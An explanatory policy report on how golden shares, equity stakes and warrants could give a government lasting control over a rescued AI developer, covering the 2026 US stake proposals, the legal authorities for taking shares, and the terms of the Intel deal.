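# Golden shares and government equity stakes as levers over a rescued AI developer

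## What golden shares and state stakes are, and why AI developers come into it

A golden share (or special share) gives its holder a veto over certain named decisions by a company. It is usually a single share with little or no economic value. British governments made the device familiar in the 1980s, when they sold state-owned companies to private investors but kept a golden share in some of them so that a minister could still block, for example, a takeover. An equity stake is ordinary ownership of part of a company. The owner of 10% of the shares has a claim on a tenth of the company's value and usually a tenth of the votes.

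A government that rescues a failing company with public money or guarantees can ask for a golden share, an equity stake or both. The choice matters most some years later, when the company has recovered, meaning that it can finance itself privately and has repaid, or could repay, the state. By then the company no longer needs the government's goodwill, and the government has only the rights it put in writing at the time of the rescue. For a developer of large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the rights that matter most concern who may use a new model and who may buy what is needed to run it.

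### What each instrument allows

The core of a golden share is a consent right, or veto, which lets its holder block certain listed decisions by withholding agreement. Suppose a minister holds a veto over publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the power to keep them private is considerable. But the minister cannot order the company to test the model for longer or to hire more safety staff. At most, she can bargain by attaching conditions to her consent. The veto also covers only the listed decisions. If the list includes "sale of the company" and the company instead licenses its best model to a rival, the veto does not apply.

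Ordinary shares let their holders vote to elect directors and to approve mergers and changes to the charter, the founding legal document that binds the company and all its shareholders. Shareholders do not normally vote on a model release, which means making a model available to anyone outside the team that built it, whether selected partners, paying users or everyone. Managers decide that, under the directors' supervision. A state with 20% of the votes therefore has no direct say over a release, and the other shareholders can outvote it on any matter that does go to a vote if they act together. The state does receive dividends, and the proceeds when it sells its shares.

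A golden share or an equity stake can come with a seat on the board or a right to information. A director sees the board's papers and votes on its decisions, but owes a duty to the company and cannot simply carry out a ministry's instructions. The holder of a golden share needs information because it cannot veto a decision that it learns about only afterwards.

| What the state can do | With an equity stake | With a golden share |
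|---|---|---|
| Refuse a decision | Only with enough votes, on matters that go to shareholders | Yes, for each decision on the list |
| Vote at shareholders' meetings | Yes, usually in proportion to its shares | Usually not |
| Share in profit | Yes, in proportion to its shares | No, or only a token amount |
| Appoint a director | With enough votes, or by agreement | Only if the share's terms allow it |
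| See internal information | Little more than other shareholders see, unless an agreement adds to it | Only if the share's terms allow it |
| Keep its position when the company issues new shares | No: its percentage falls | Yes: the list of vetoes stays the same |

The fall in percentage in the last row is called dilution. A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price for a set period, sometimes only if a stated event occurs. It lets the state benefit from a later rise in the shares' value but gives it no votes in the meantime. Preferred stock is a class of shares whose special rights are set out in the company's charter, and a golden share can take that legal form. A company redeems a share by cancelling it, usually in return for its face value. This ends the share's rights, so a golden share that the company may redeem at will is worth very little to the state.

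Public debate often treats golden shares and equity stakes as the same thing. For example, the American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical analysis from a US think tank, refers to "direct equity stakes – or 'golden shares'" in dozens of companies. Two recent American deals show the difference. The government holds an equity stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Cappelletti and Kim (2026) put at 10% in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*. It took a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto the shutdown of production facilities and certain other decisions, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

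### Why a rescue creates the bargaining moment

Shareholders of a successful company ordinarily have no reason to give a government a veto, because it lowers the price a buyer would pay and slows down decisions. A company that needs a rescue is running out of cash, and private lenders have refused it or offered terms it cannot meet. Its shareholders may lose everything if the state does not step in, so they will accept a veto over some future sale and agree to a charter change they would have voted down a year earlier.

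The state has the stronger bargaining position only until it pays for the rescue. Once the company has the money, the government can obtain further rights only by offering something else. It therefore has to ask for any veto it may want five years later in the week of the rescue, when its officials are also trying to keep the company's services running and have little time to draft terms.

A government also can't always count on reaching an agreement. The Trump administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines earlier in 2026, but according to Cappelletti and Kim the airline could not reach a deal, and it closed. A threat to let a company close only works if the government can accept the result, as it could with an airline. If an AI developer's models run inside government departments and the armed forces, the company's negotiators might doubt the threat and hold out for money with fewer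 conditions. An earlier stake could strengthen that doubt, because a government that already owns part of a company has more to lose if it fails, and so bargains from a weaker position when the company asks for help. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports that several unnamed people believed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested public stakes to the president to insulate his company. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one of them said. They were guessing at Altman's motive, but a stake would weaken the government's position whatever he intended.

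### Why an AI developer is harder to hold than a steelmaker

A veto over plant closures suits a steel company because a mill stays where it is, and closing or selling one takes months and is hard to hide. An AI developer's main assets can be moved or transferred more quickly and with less public notice.

Model weights are computer files, so the company can copy them to a buyer's machines and keep the originals. An outsider would not notice anything missing, and a veto after the transfer could not retrieve the copy. The company also rents much of its computing capacity from cloud companies, which own the data centres. It can transfer those contracts to someone else where their terms allow, or let them expire, which involves no sale for the state to block. Staff can also resign. If a rival hires the forty people who know how to train the next model, the rescued company may lose most of what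 the state paid to preserve, even if it keeps every asset on its balance sheet.

The assets of an AI developer are easier to move than a factory, but using them at scale still depends on a few large suppliers that a government can find and question. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that a government would struggle to take over a leading developer outright, partly because these developers are embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchasing, energy deals and the labour market for researchers. The same ties slow down anyone who wants to move the business elsewhere. A buyer of weights needs many chips to serve a large model to customers, and only a handful of cloud companies can supply them on that scale. Public reports cited in the essay suggest that one of these companies, Amazon's cloud business, noticed a possible way around the safeguards on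 Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and alerted US officials in 2026.

The Fable 5 affair also bears on whether a state needs shares at all. After the alert, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release, without owning any part of the company. The Cairo Review essay concludes that authority over release now matters more than ownership. This is a serious argument against using an equity stake for control, but a weaker one against a golden share, which is itself a form of authority over decisions. The essay describes officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvising in June, with no settled procedure for a disagreement. A veto in the charter would at least fix in advance who decides and on what.

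### The proposals of 2026

Discussion of whether the American public should own part of the AI industry advanced quickly in 2026, and nearly all of it concerned equity stakes. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper to give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. Altman had already been pressing the idea on administration officials in private, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and people in the industry had discussed stakes of between 1% and 5%.

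On 5 June President Trump discussed the idea with reporters on Air Force One. He described an arrangement that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and said that AI executives would visit the White House to discuss it, probably the following week. The Washington Examiner found that no such meeting had been scheduled and that some AI companies had not taken part in the conversations he described. In Semafor's mid-June article *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, the reporter judged that a government stake would likely never materialise.

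Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted far more. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales and describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The shares would go into a fund that could not sell them. Sanders's office estimated the fund's worth at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes, and the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, reserves one seat for a specialist in AI safety.

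Of the 2026 proposals, Sanders's comes closest to the purpose of a golden share. He told reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. His proposal would give the public that ability through voting shares, which requires a large stake. A 50% tax paid in shares would not necessarily give the fund half the votes. As the American Action Forum pointed out in *An End to AI Competition*, the companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares owes half that number and issues 50 new ones, the fund owns 50 out of 150, or a third. For the fund to own half, the company must issue 100. The fund would need half the votes to block a decision that requires a simple majority, so a third would not be enough. A golden share avoids this problem because a single share lets its holder veto any decision on a specified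 list.

Altman met Sanders that month and told him that he supported public equity but not at 50%. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5%. Deutscher calculated that this stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March. The talks were at an early stage, other developers might have to do the same, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Deutscher wrote that it was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for anything like the U.S. Steel veto.

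Freifeld and Alper of Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* cautioned that the denial rested on that unnamed source. These reports do not show that Anthropic refused a stake. The Sanders bill's summary quotes an earlier Anthropic proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", which suggests that the company had no objection to public ownership in principle.

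Critics of these plans worried about the state's position as an owner. Axios observed in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a shareholder that profits when a company grows has a reason to let it grow. The American Action Forum warned that a government with directors on the boards of several rivals could end up steering the whole industry, even though US antitrust law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. Both worries apply even when companies are not in trouble, as was the case in the summer of 2026. Many AI firms made no profit, as Sanders acknowledged, but investors were still funding them. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, all expected to sell shares to the public. They could turn down an offer from Washington and raise money elsewhere, so what they were willing to give in June is a poor guide to what a failing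 company would have to give.

Little has happened since July. In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, the president said he would not nationalise the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No agreement had become public by early December.

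No rescue of a large developer had come to light either, although people had begun to argue about one. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urged Democrats to reject in advance any use of public funds to bail out the industry, which it regarded as financially precarious. Five days later, the opinion article *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) criticized a bill as full of giveaways to AI companies. Help of that sort goes to a whole sector rather than to a particular company close to failure, so it gives the state no occasion to ask that company for a share. The Sanders bill would go further than the campaigners in one respect, by legally barring its own fund from paying for a bailout, but its summary does not mention other public money.

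### An example company

The example here is invented because no real case exists. An AI developer has 80 million shares and is about to run out of cash. The state invests $12 billion and receives 20 million new shares at $600 each. The company now has 100 million shares, worth $60 billion in total, and the state owns 20% of them. The state also receives one golden share, which lets it veto some model releases and some asset sales.

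Three years later the company has recovered. It has issued another 33.3 million shares to new investors and employees. This diluted every earlier holder's stake by a quarter, so the state's fell from 20% to 15%. The company is now worth $400 billion, or $3,000 a share, which makes the state's 20 million shares worth $60 billion, five times what it paid.

| | At the rescue | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
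| Value of the company | $60 billion | $400 billion |
| Shares in existence | 100 million | 133.3 million |
| State's ordinary shares | 20 million (20%) | 20 million (15%) |
| Value of the state's ordinary shares | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| Golden shares | 1 | 1 |

The state's investment has grown in value, but its share of the votes has fallen from 20% to 15%. The state's bargaining position has weakened more than that fall suggests. At the rescue, $12 billion was a fifth of the company's value and nobody else would provide it. Three years later, the company could raise the same sum by selling private investors new shares amounting to about 3% of the business. Its managers now have good reason to ask for the golden share back, and enough money to make the state an attractive offer.

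## Finding the legal power to take a share in the United States

A US federal agency may do only what Congress has authorised, and no general law lets the government buy shares in private companies. Congress has given that power to a few bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* lists the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests mainly abroad, and the Small Business Administration. Neither is suited to rescuing a large AI developer, so officials would have to read a law written for another purpose very broadly or ask Congress for a new one.

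A weak legal basis may cause no trouble during the rescue, because a company that needs the money will not sue. Once the company has recovered, managers who want to end the government's veto can ask a court to rule that the government never had the power to take it.

### Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve

The rescue of the insurer AIG led to the fullest argument over this question in an American court. On 16 September 2008, when AIG was about to run out of cash, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion. The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets it lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In return, AIG had to pay high interest and issue convertible preferred stock that carried 79.9% of the votes. A trust held the stock for the benefit of the US Treasury. AIG's directors accepted that evening because the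 alternative was bankruptcy.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the company's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for tens of billions of dollars on behalf of itself and other shareholders. It argued that the government had taken the shareholders' property without the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. Alternatively, it argued that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the stock, a claim known as illegal exaction.

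In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims accepted the second argument in *Starr International v. United States*. He held that Section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve charge interest, but that no law let it take ownership of the borrower. The directors' agreement made no difference, because an agency cannot obtain by contract a power Congress has withheld. Yet he awarded the shareholders nothing. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would probably have been worthless, so the illegal demand had not left them worse off.

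Both sides appealed. In May 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right. The judges reasoned that when a company issues too much stock for too little money, the harm falls on the company. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to bring it, and the shareholders had no standing to sue in their own name. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

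That leaves no binding ruling on whether a federal lender can demand shares without express authority. A recovered AI developer would have an easier case than Starr did. It could sue in its own name, and it would not have to prove a financial loss because it would be asking the court to cancel the golden share. The general time limit for suing the federal government is six years, and the example company in the previous section recovered in three. A court might still be reluctant to let a company keep the benefit of a rescue while escaping its terms.

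The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 closed this route for a single company. The Federal Reserve may now make emergency loans only to solvent borrowers, through programmes with "broad-based eligibility", and with the Treasury secretary's approval. A programme set up to keep one company out of bankruptcy does not qualify. The Federal Reserve could still lend to AI developers as a group, but section 13(3) gives it no express power to take shares in them.

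### The rescue laws of 2008 and 2020

Congress gave the Treasury its own rescue powers on 3 October 2008, seventeen days after AIG accepted the loan. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on "troubled assets". These included mortgages and any other financial instrument that the Treasury secretary judged it necessary to buy to keep financial markets stable. The Treasury used that power to buy new shares in hundreds of banks and to rescue General Motors and Chrysler.

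The act also required the Treasury, except in small purchases, to receive a warrant when it bought assets from a listed financial institution. The warrant had to be for preferred stock, non-voting stock, or voting stock that the Treasury agreed not to vote. Congress set a similar limit in 2020, when it let the Treasury take warrants and shares in airlines during the pandemic but forbade it to vote any ordinary shares it acquired.

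The Treasury's power to buy assets under the 2008 act ended in 2010, so that power is useful today only as a model. Congress can settle the question of authority simply, as it did when it expressly required the Treasury to take the warrants. But Congress designed both laws to give the public a share of the profit while limiting the government's say in management. The preferred stock that the Treasury bought in banks carried a few vetoes to protect the value of the investment, for example over new shares that would rank ahead of its own. A veto over model releases would have a different purpose, and a new law copied from either precedent would leave that veto open to challenge.

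### Grants under the CHIPS Act

In August 2025 the Commerce Department took a 9.9% stake in Intel in exchange for grants that the previous administration had already awarded, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories and research in the United States.

The Intel shareholder Richard Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that the exchange is void. He contends that the CHIPS Act does not authorise the department to take shares, and that only Congress can make a federal agency part-owner of a listed company. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the only forms of aid the law allows for factories are direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. Paisner also argues that Intel received nothing meaningful for its shares, because the government promised only money that the company had already earned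 or was entitled to.

Opponents also point to the law's history. Congress did not adopt an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required companies to give equity in return for aid, according to the LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who helped write the act, told reporters that "the intent was not for this to happen", according to the Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act* (2025). Neither point would decide a case, because Congress can reject a requirement and still leave a department free to negotiate for shares, and courts give little weight to a legislator's account of a law years after its passage.

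The reply relies on a broad clause in the act, which lets the commerce secretary enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms he considers appropriate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such deals, says the department's theory appears to rest on this clause and on a power to require payments as a condition of support. On that view, shares are a form of payment. Past practice offers some support, as GAO found that by July 2025 the department had negotiated agreements for companies to share profits above a set threshold on 27 of 40 projects. Shares go further because they make the government an owner, which is a lot to infer from a general clause about terms.

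The department has a better answer to the charge that it gave Intel nothing. GAO found that the department removed the construction and production milestones Intel had yet to meet and treated all six of the company's projects as complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. Intel could therefore collect the money without meeting the original schedule. This makes the exchange look more like a real bargain, but even a real bargain would not give the department a power that the statute does not.

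Eleven days after Intel's board approved the deal, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel read the same clause narrowly. Its opinion, *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), called the clause "the antithesis of a specific authorization". That phrase is useful to Paisner's lawyers, but the opinion does not settle whether the clause covers a 9.9% stake, because it applied a law that requires an agency to have specific authority before setting up or acquiring certain corporations.

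No court had ruled on the Intel deal by early December 2026. Paisner sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March, asking it to cancel the shares. The case moved to federal court in April, and Justia's copy of the docket, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists motions to dismiss from both Intel and the Commerce Department on 21 May. A hearing is due on 10 December, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Paisner has tried to avoid Starr's problem by bringing his main claims on Intel's behalf, so he must convince the judge that asking Intel's board to sue would have been futile.

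He argues that the directors gave in to threats. According to Intel's notes of an August 2025 call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers respond that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Yet when Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that some or all of it might turn out to be "unauthorized, void or voidable".

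Even if the government wins, the CHIPS Act would be of little use in rescuing an AI developer. The department has taken equity in SandboxAQ, which received $500 million to develop semiconductor materials using AI, but a company that trains language models has a weaker connection to chipmaking. The programme is also too small. The rescue in the previous section's example cost $12 billion, while GAO's figures show about $3.8 billion of the factory money unawarded, and the whole research budget was $11 billion.

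### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president support industries that national defence depends on. Since mid-2025 the Defense Department has announced several equity stakes, including 15% of the rare-earths company MP Materials and $1 billion in a missile business owned by L3Harris. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concluded that these purchases were probably unlawful.

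The most likely basis is section 303, under which the president may "make provision" for buying industrial resources or developing production capabilities. Government lawyers could argue that buying shares develops a company's capacity to produce, or that raising capital is a "service" the government may buy. Press replies that Congress first used "make provision" in a section about contracts for raw materials. At the time, the act also had a separate title for requisitioning property, and much of that title would have been unnecessary if section 303 already covered interests in private companies.

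Section 303 also requires the president to certify personally that a shortfall threatens national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to fill it in time, and that the proposed action is the most cost-effective remedy. These findings would be hard to make for an AI developer whose rivals sell the armed forces comparable models. The president must also notify Congress, which must authorise spending above $50 million in advance unless he waives that requirement to avert a shortfall.

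The administration seems to have doubted its authority at first. It asked Congress to let the Defense Department take equity stakes, but Congress left the provision out of the defence act for 2026. The department has also relied on its Industrial Base Fund, but in December 2025 Congress listed the ways that fund may pay out money and did not include share purchases. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give equity authority to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, with limits on how much it could invest and in which fields.

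Most outsiders lack standing to challenge a stake. Press identifies an exception where the department also buys from the company. A competitor that loses a contract could file a bid protest, arguing that the government had a financial interest in the winner. AI developers compete for defence contracts, so a rival might bring a case even though the rescued company would not.

### Reviews of foreign takeovers

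The U.S. government has already obtained a golden share under another part of the Defense Production Act, section 721. That section governs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that examines foreign investments for national security risks. When CFIUS finds a risk, the parties can often win approval by signing a national security agreement, which Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) describes as a contract between them and the government. In June 2025 President Trump approved the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on condition that the parties sign such an agreement, which included a golden share.

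Such agreements had often given the government a say over directors and some operating decisions. But Cravath's lawyers noted that before 2025 the government mainly enforced them after the fact, through fines and other remedies. A golden share lets the government, as a shareholder, block a decision beforehand. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, found nothing to prevent CFIUS from demanding a golden share without the president. They warned that the committee could now "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable connection to national or economic security.

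That warning is too broad, because CFIUS has power only over transactions that involve a foreign investor. It can review foreign takeovers of American businesses and, since 2018, some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology. If the US government and American investors put up all the money for a rescue, CFIUS would have no foreign investment to review, so the government could not demand a golden share in exchange for approval.

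CFIUS could have jurisdiction if a foreign fund joins the rescue or already owns part of the developer. It can review past investments that nobody reported to it, although a small passive holding usually falls outside its jurisdiction. Any conditions it imposes must address a risk that arises from the foreign investment. A limit on the fund's access to model weights would easily meet that test, but a permanent veto over every release to American customers would be much harder to justify. The company could also avoid such a demand by turning away a new investor.

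### The Government Corporation Control Act

Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945 to stop agencies from moving public business into corporations that Congress did not supervise. Under the Act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Anyone using the Act to challenge a golden share in an existing developer would therefore have to show that the government had acquired the company and that the company acted as an agency.

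The Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 2025 that to acquire a corporation, an agency must typically obtain enough stock to exercise functional control. A right to veto a few listed decisions should fall short of that, but the longer the list, the greater the risk that a court would find functional control. A court might well find it in a single share if the government could appoint directors and block the budget, the choice of chief executive and every model release.

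To decide whether a corporation acts as an agency, the office considers who created it, what it does, who funds it and how far the government controls its operations. A developer that private investors founded and that sells mostly to private customers has a good argument on the first two factors that it is not an agency, but the rescue weakens its argument on funding. The office also thought that a corporation's freedom to change its charter might be "highly relevant", and a golden share usually restricts that freedom so that the other shareholders cannot remove the veto.

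The government can use this law to escape its own agreements. The 2025 opinion concerned Natcast, a non-profit that the Commerce Department helped create to run a semiconductor research centre. The department cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award, arguing that Natcast had been created illegally, and Natcast dismissed its staff and closed, GAO reported. A later administration that disliked a golden share could look for a similar argument.

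### What a rescue statute would have to say

None of the existing laws gives a secure basis for a veto over a domestic AI developer, so Congress would have to supply one. The central provision could be short:

> The Secretary may acquire and hold one share of preferred stock in a company that receives assistance under this Act. The share may entitle the Secretary to refuse consent to the release of an AI model or the transfer of its weights, and this right shall continue after the company repays the assistance.

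The first sentence would give the government the express authority that Judge Wheeler could not find in the AIG case. Without the second, the company could argue that Congress, by authorising only "equity", had meant an investment, as in 2008 and 2020, and not a veto over products. The reference to repayment would counter the argument that a power granted for a rescue ends with the rescue.

The act should also name the department that will hold the share. The American Action Forum noted that the 2026 proposals did not name one. The act should state that it specifically authorises the holding for the purposes of the Government Corporation Control Act and that the company does not become an agency.

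State company law is another possible basis for a challenge. Paisner accuses Intel's directors of breaching their duties by accepting the deal, and a developer's shareholders could make the same claim against its directors. Congress could declare the share valid despite any contrary state law and protect directors who accept the statutory terms in good faith. The government should also provide new money under the agreement, so that nobody can say it sold the company something the company already owned.

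Congress can also limit lawsuits. The 2008 act barred courts from issuing injunctions against the Treasury's main rescue powers except to remedy a violation of the Constitution. A new act could add a short deadline for any challenge, so the company would have to object while it still needed help. No statute can rule out constitutional claims, and a veto over model releases would attract a free-speech claim under the First Amendment. A later Congress could also repeal the act, perhaps at the request of the company once it had grown rich.

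The law would have to be in place before the company failed. The 2008 act took 13 days to become law, longer than AIG could have waited for its money. The Treasury sent Congress its proposal on 20 September, the House voted a version down on 29 September, and the president signed the act on 3 October.

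## Taking ordinary shares and warrants: the Intel deal

The US government's purchase of Intel shares in August 2025 is a useful model for a stake in a rescued AI developer. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and needed outside money to build chip factories, though it was not about to fail. The contract is public, and Intel's share price has since risen to almost three times what the government paid, so the deal also shows what happens to such terms as a company recovers. A court is still considering whether the Commerce Department had the power to make the deal.

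### What the government received and gave up

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares, an average of $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion of this was CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been promised but not paid. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme under the same act that pays Intel to make secure chips for the armed forces. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, so the government got a discount of about 17%.

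On 27 August the Commerce Department paid the CHIPS money and received 274.6 million shares. Intel put the other 158.7 million in escrow and releases one for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it receives. The department cannot vote those shares until Intel releases them. If the programme ends before the government has paid in full, the department gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

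Intel described the stake as 9.9%, but that percentage leaves the new shares out of the total. The contract's numbers imply that Intel had 4.377 billion shares before the deal, and the government's 433.3 million shares are 9.9% of that. Once Intel had issued all the new shares, the government held 9.0%. Intel then sold more stock, including 214.8 million shares to the chipmaker Nvidia (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). By April 2026 Intel had 5.026 billion shares (Intel, 2026), so the government's stake was about 8.6%.

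Intel announced that the government got no board seat, no governance rights and no right to information beyond what other shareholders receive. The government also gave up most of the conditions in Intel's 2024 grant contract, including a share of the profits from successful projects and requirements on workforce policy. Intel (2024) reported that the contract restricted any deal that left it with less than 50.1% of its factory business if that business became a separate company. According to Intel, the 2025 amendment dropped the contract's limits on changes of control, except those on deals with prohibited persons or "foreign entities of concern".

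The other surviving conditions come from the CHIPS Act. They limit Intel's expansion in certain countries and its joint research with certain foreign organisations, and stop it from spending the awards on dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaks them, the department may be able to demand its money back. The government therefore had more control over Intel's business as a grant-maker than it has as one of the company's largest shareholders.

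### The duty to vote with the board

Under Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025), the department must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that the board does not. It may vote as it likes only on a proposal that would:

- involve Intel breaking the agreement or the warrant;
- reject, end or otherwise seriously harm Intel's relationship with the federal government;
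- seriously weaken Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

The department also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

The exception for harm to Intel's relationship with the government is so broad that officials could try to apply it to almost any transaction they disliked. But it matters only when shareholders vote. Delaware law, which governs Intel, requires a shareholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but the board can usually sell a single division without one.

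The clause strengthens the managers in ordinary years. If every share votes and the government must vote its 8.6% with the board, an investor who wants to replace the directors needs the support of almost 55% of the other shares. A similar clause would be dangerous in the rescue of an AI developer that had also issued a golden share. Once the company had recovered, its board could propose removing the golden share from the charter, and the state might have to vote its ordinary shares in favour. Intel's exceptions would probably free the state from that obligation, but a government drafting a new agreement should explicitly exempt votes on removing the golden share.

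The department could not sell any of its shares until 27 August 2026, and it may now sell them only in offerings to a wide range of investors. That stops it from selling them all to a single buyer, such as a competitor.

### Putting a price on an asset sale

The government also received a warrant to discourage Intel from selling its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and outside customers. The warrant lets the department buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The department can use it only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%, and only until 27 August 2030.

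The department would not actually pay $20 and receive a share. Intel would owe it the difference between $20 and the average market price over the previous 15 trading days, and could choose to pay in cash or in new shares of equal value:

> Cost to Intel = 240.5 million × (share price − $20)

The government would gain no votes if Intel chose cash. If Intel chose shares, the government would receive fewer than the 240.5 million in the warrant, for example about 160 million at a share price of $59.70.

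That was Intel's share price at midday on 4 December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). The table compares the cost at that price, at $25 (close to the market price when Intel signed) and at the record closing price of June 2026. The last column uses the April 2026 share count throughout.

| Intel's share price | Cost of giving up control of the foundry business | Cost as a share of Intel's market value |
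|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | Nothing | 0% |
| $25 | $1.2 billion | 1.0% |
| $59.70 (4 December 2026) | $9.5 billion | 3.2% |
| $140.94 (22 June 2026) | $29.1 billion | 4.1% |
| Any price after 27 August 2030 | Nothing | 0% |

When the share price rises from $25 to $59.70, it grows about 2.4-fold, but the warrant's cost grows almost eightfold because Intel owes nothing on the first $20 of each share's value. This is useful in a rescue because a fixed fine that hurts a failing company may be trivial once it has recovered, whereas the warrant's cost grows with the share price. However, the warrant covers shares equal to 4.8% of Intel's total, so its cost cannot exceed 4.8% of the company's value.

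A warrant discourages a sale but, unlike a veto, cannot block it. Suppose a buyer offers $15 billion more than the foundry business is worth to Intel. At the December price, Intel could accept, pay the government $9.5 billion and still be more than $5 billion better off.

Intel can also sell 49% of the foundry business, or stop investing in it, without triggering the warrant. Selling a controlling stake takes many months, so Intel could sign a deal before August 2030 and hand over control after the warrant expires. The government might argue that this delay broke Intel's promise not to evade the warrant's terms, but waiting for a right to expire is hard to describe as evasion.

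Briefly's *Intel's deal with Trump includes penalty for selling fabs* quotes an Intel executive who described the warrant as "a little bit of friction" against a sale that the government would not want. TechCrunch's *Trump administration's deal is structured to prevent Intel from selling foundry unit* reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expected the warrant to expire unused. Its expiry would not prove that it had prevented a sale, because Intel may never have wanted to sell control during the warrant's five-year term.

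The same device would work less well for an AI developer. Suppose the state had taken a warrant in the example company for 5 million shares at the rescue price of $600, usable only if the company transferred its best model's weights to another firm. Three years later, at $3,000 a share, a transfer would cost the company $12 billion, or 3% of its value. A rich rival could add that sum to its offer and still get the weights, leaving the state with $12 billion. That may be acceptable if the state mainly wants compensation for lost jobs or tax revenue, but not if it believes that the rival cannot keep the weights secure.

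### What a percentage buys in votes

In Britain, changing a company's articles requires 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than 25% of the voting rights can block a change. A smaller stake can be enough if other shareholders don't vote.

In the example company, the state owns 20% of the shares after the rescue. If three quarters of all shares vote, the state has 26.7% of the votes cast, just enough to block a change to the articles under the British rule. Three years later, the state has sold no shares, but dilution has cut its stake to 15%. At the same turnout, it now has 20% of the votes cast and can no longer block the change by itself.

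The state could ask for the right to buy part of every new issue, but using that right is expensive. To keep its 20% stake, it would have had to buy 6.7 million of the 33.3 million new shares, which at $3,000 each would have cost $20 billion, more than the original rescue.

Founder shares can weaken the state's position further. Many technology companies give their founders shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Suppose the founders of the example company hold 20 million shares with ten votes each. Three years after the rescue, they would have 200 million votes out of 313.3 million, or 64%. The state would have the same number of shares but only 20 million votes, or 6.4%.

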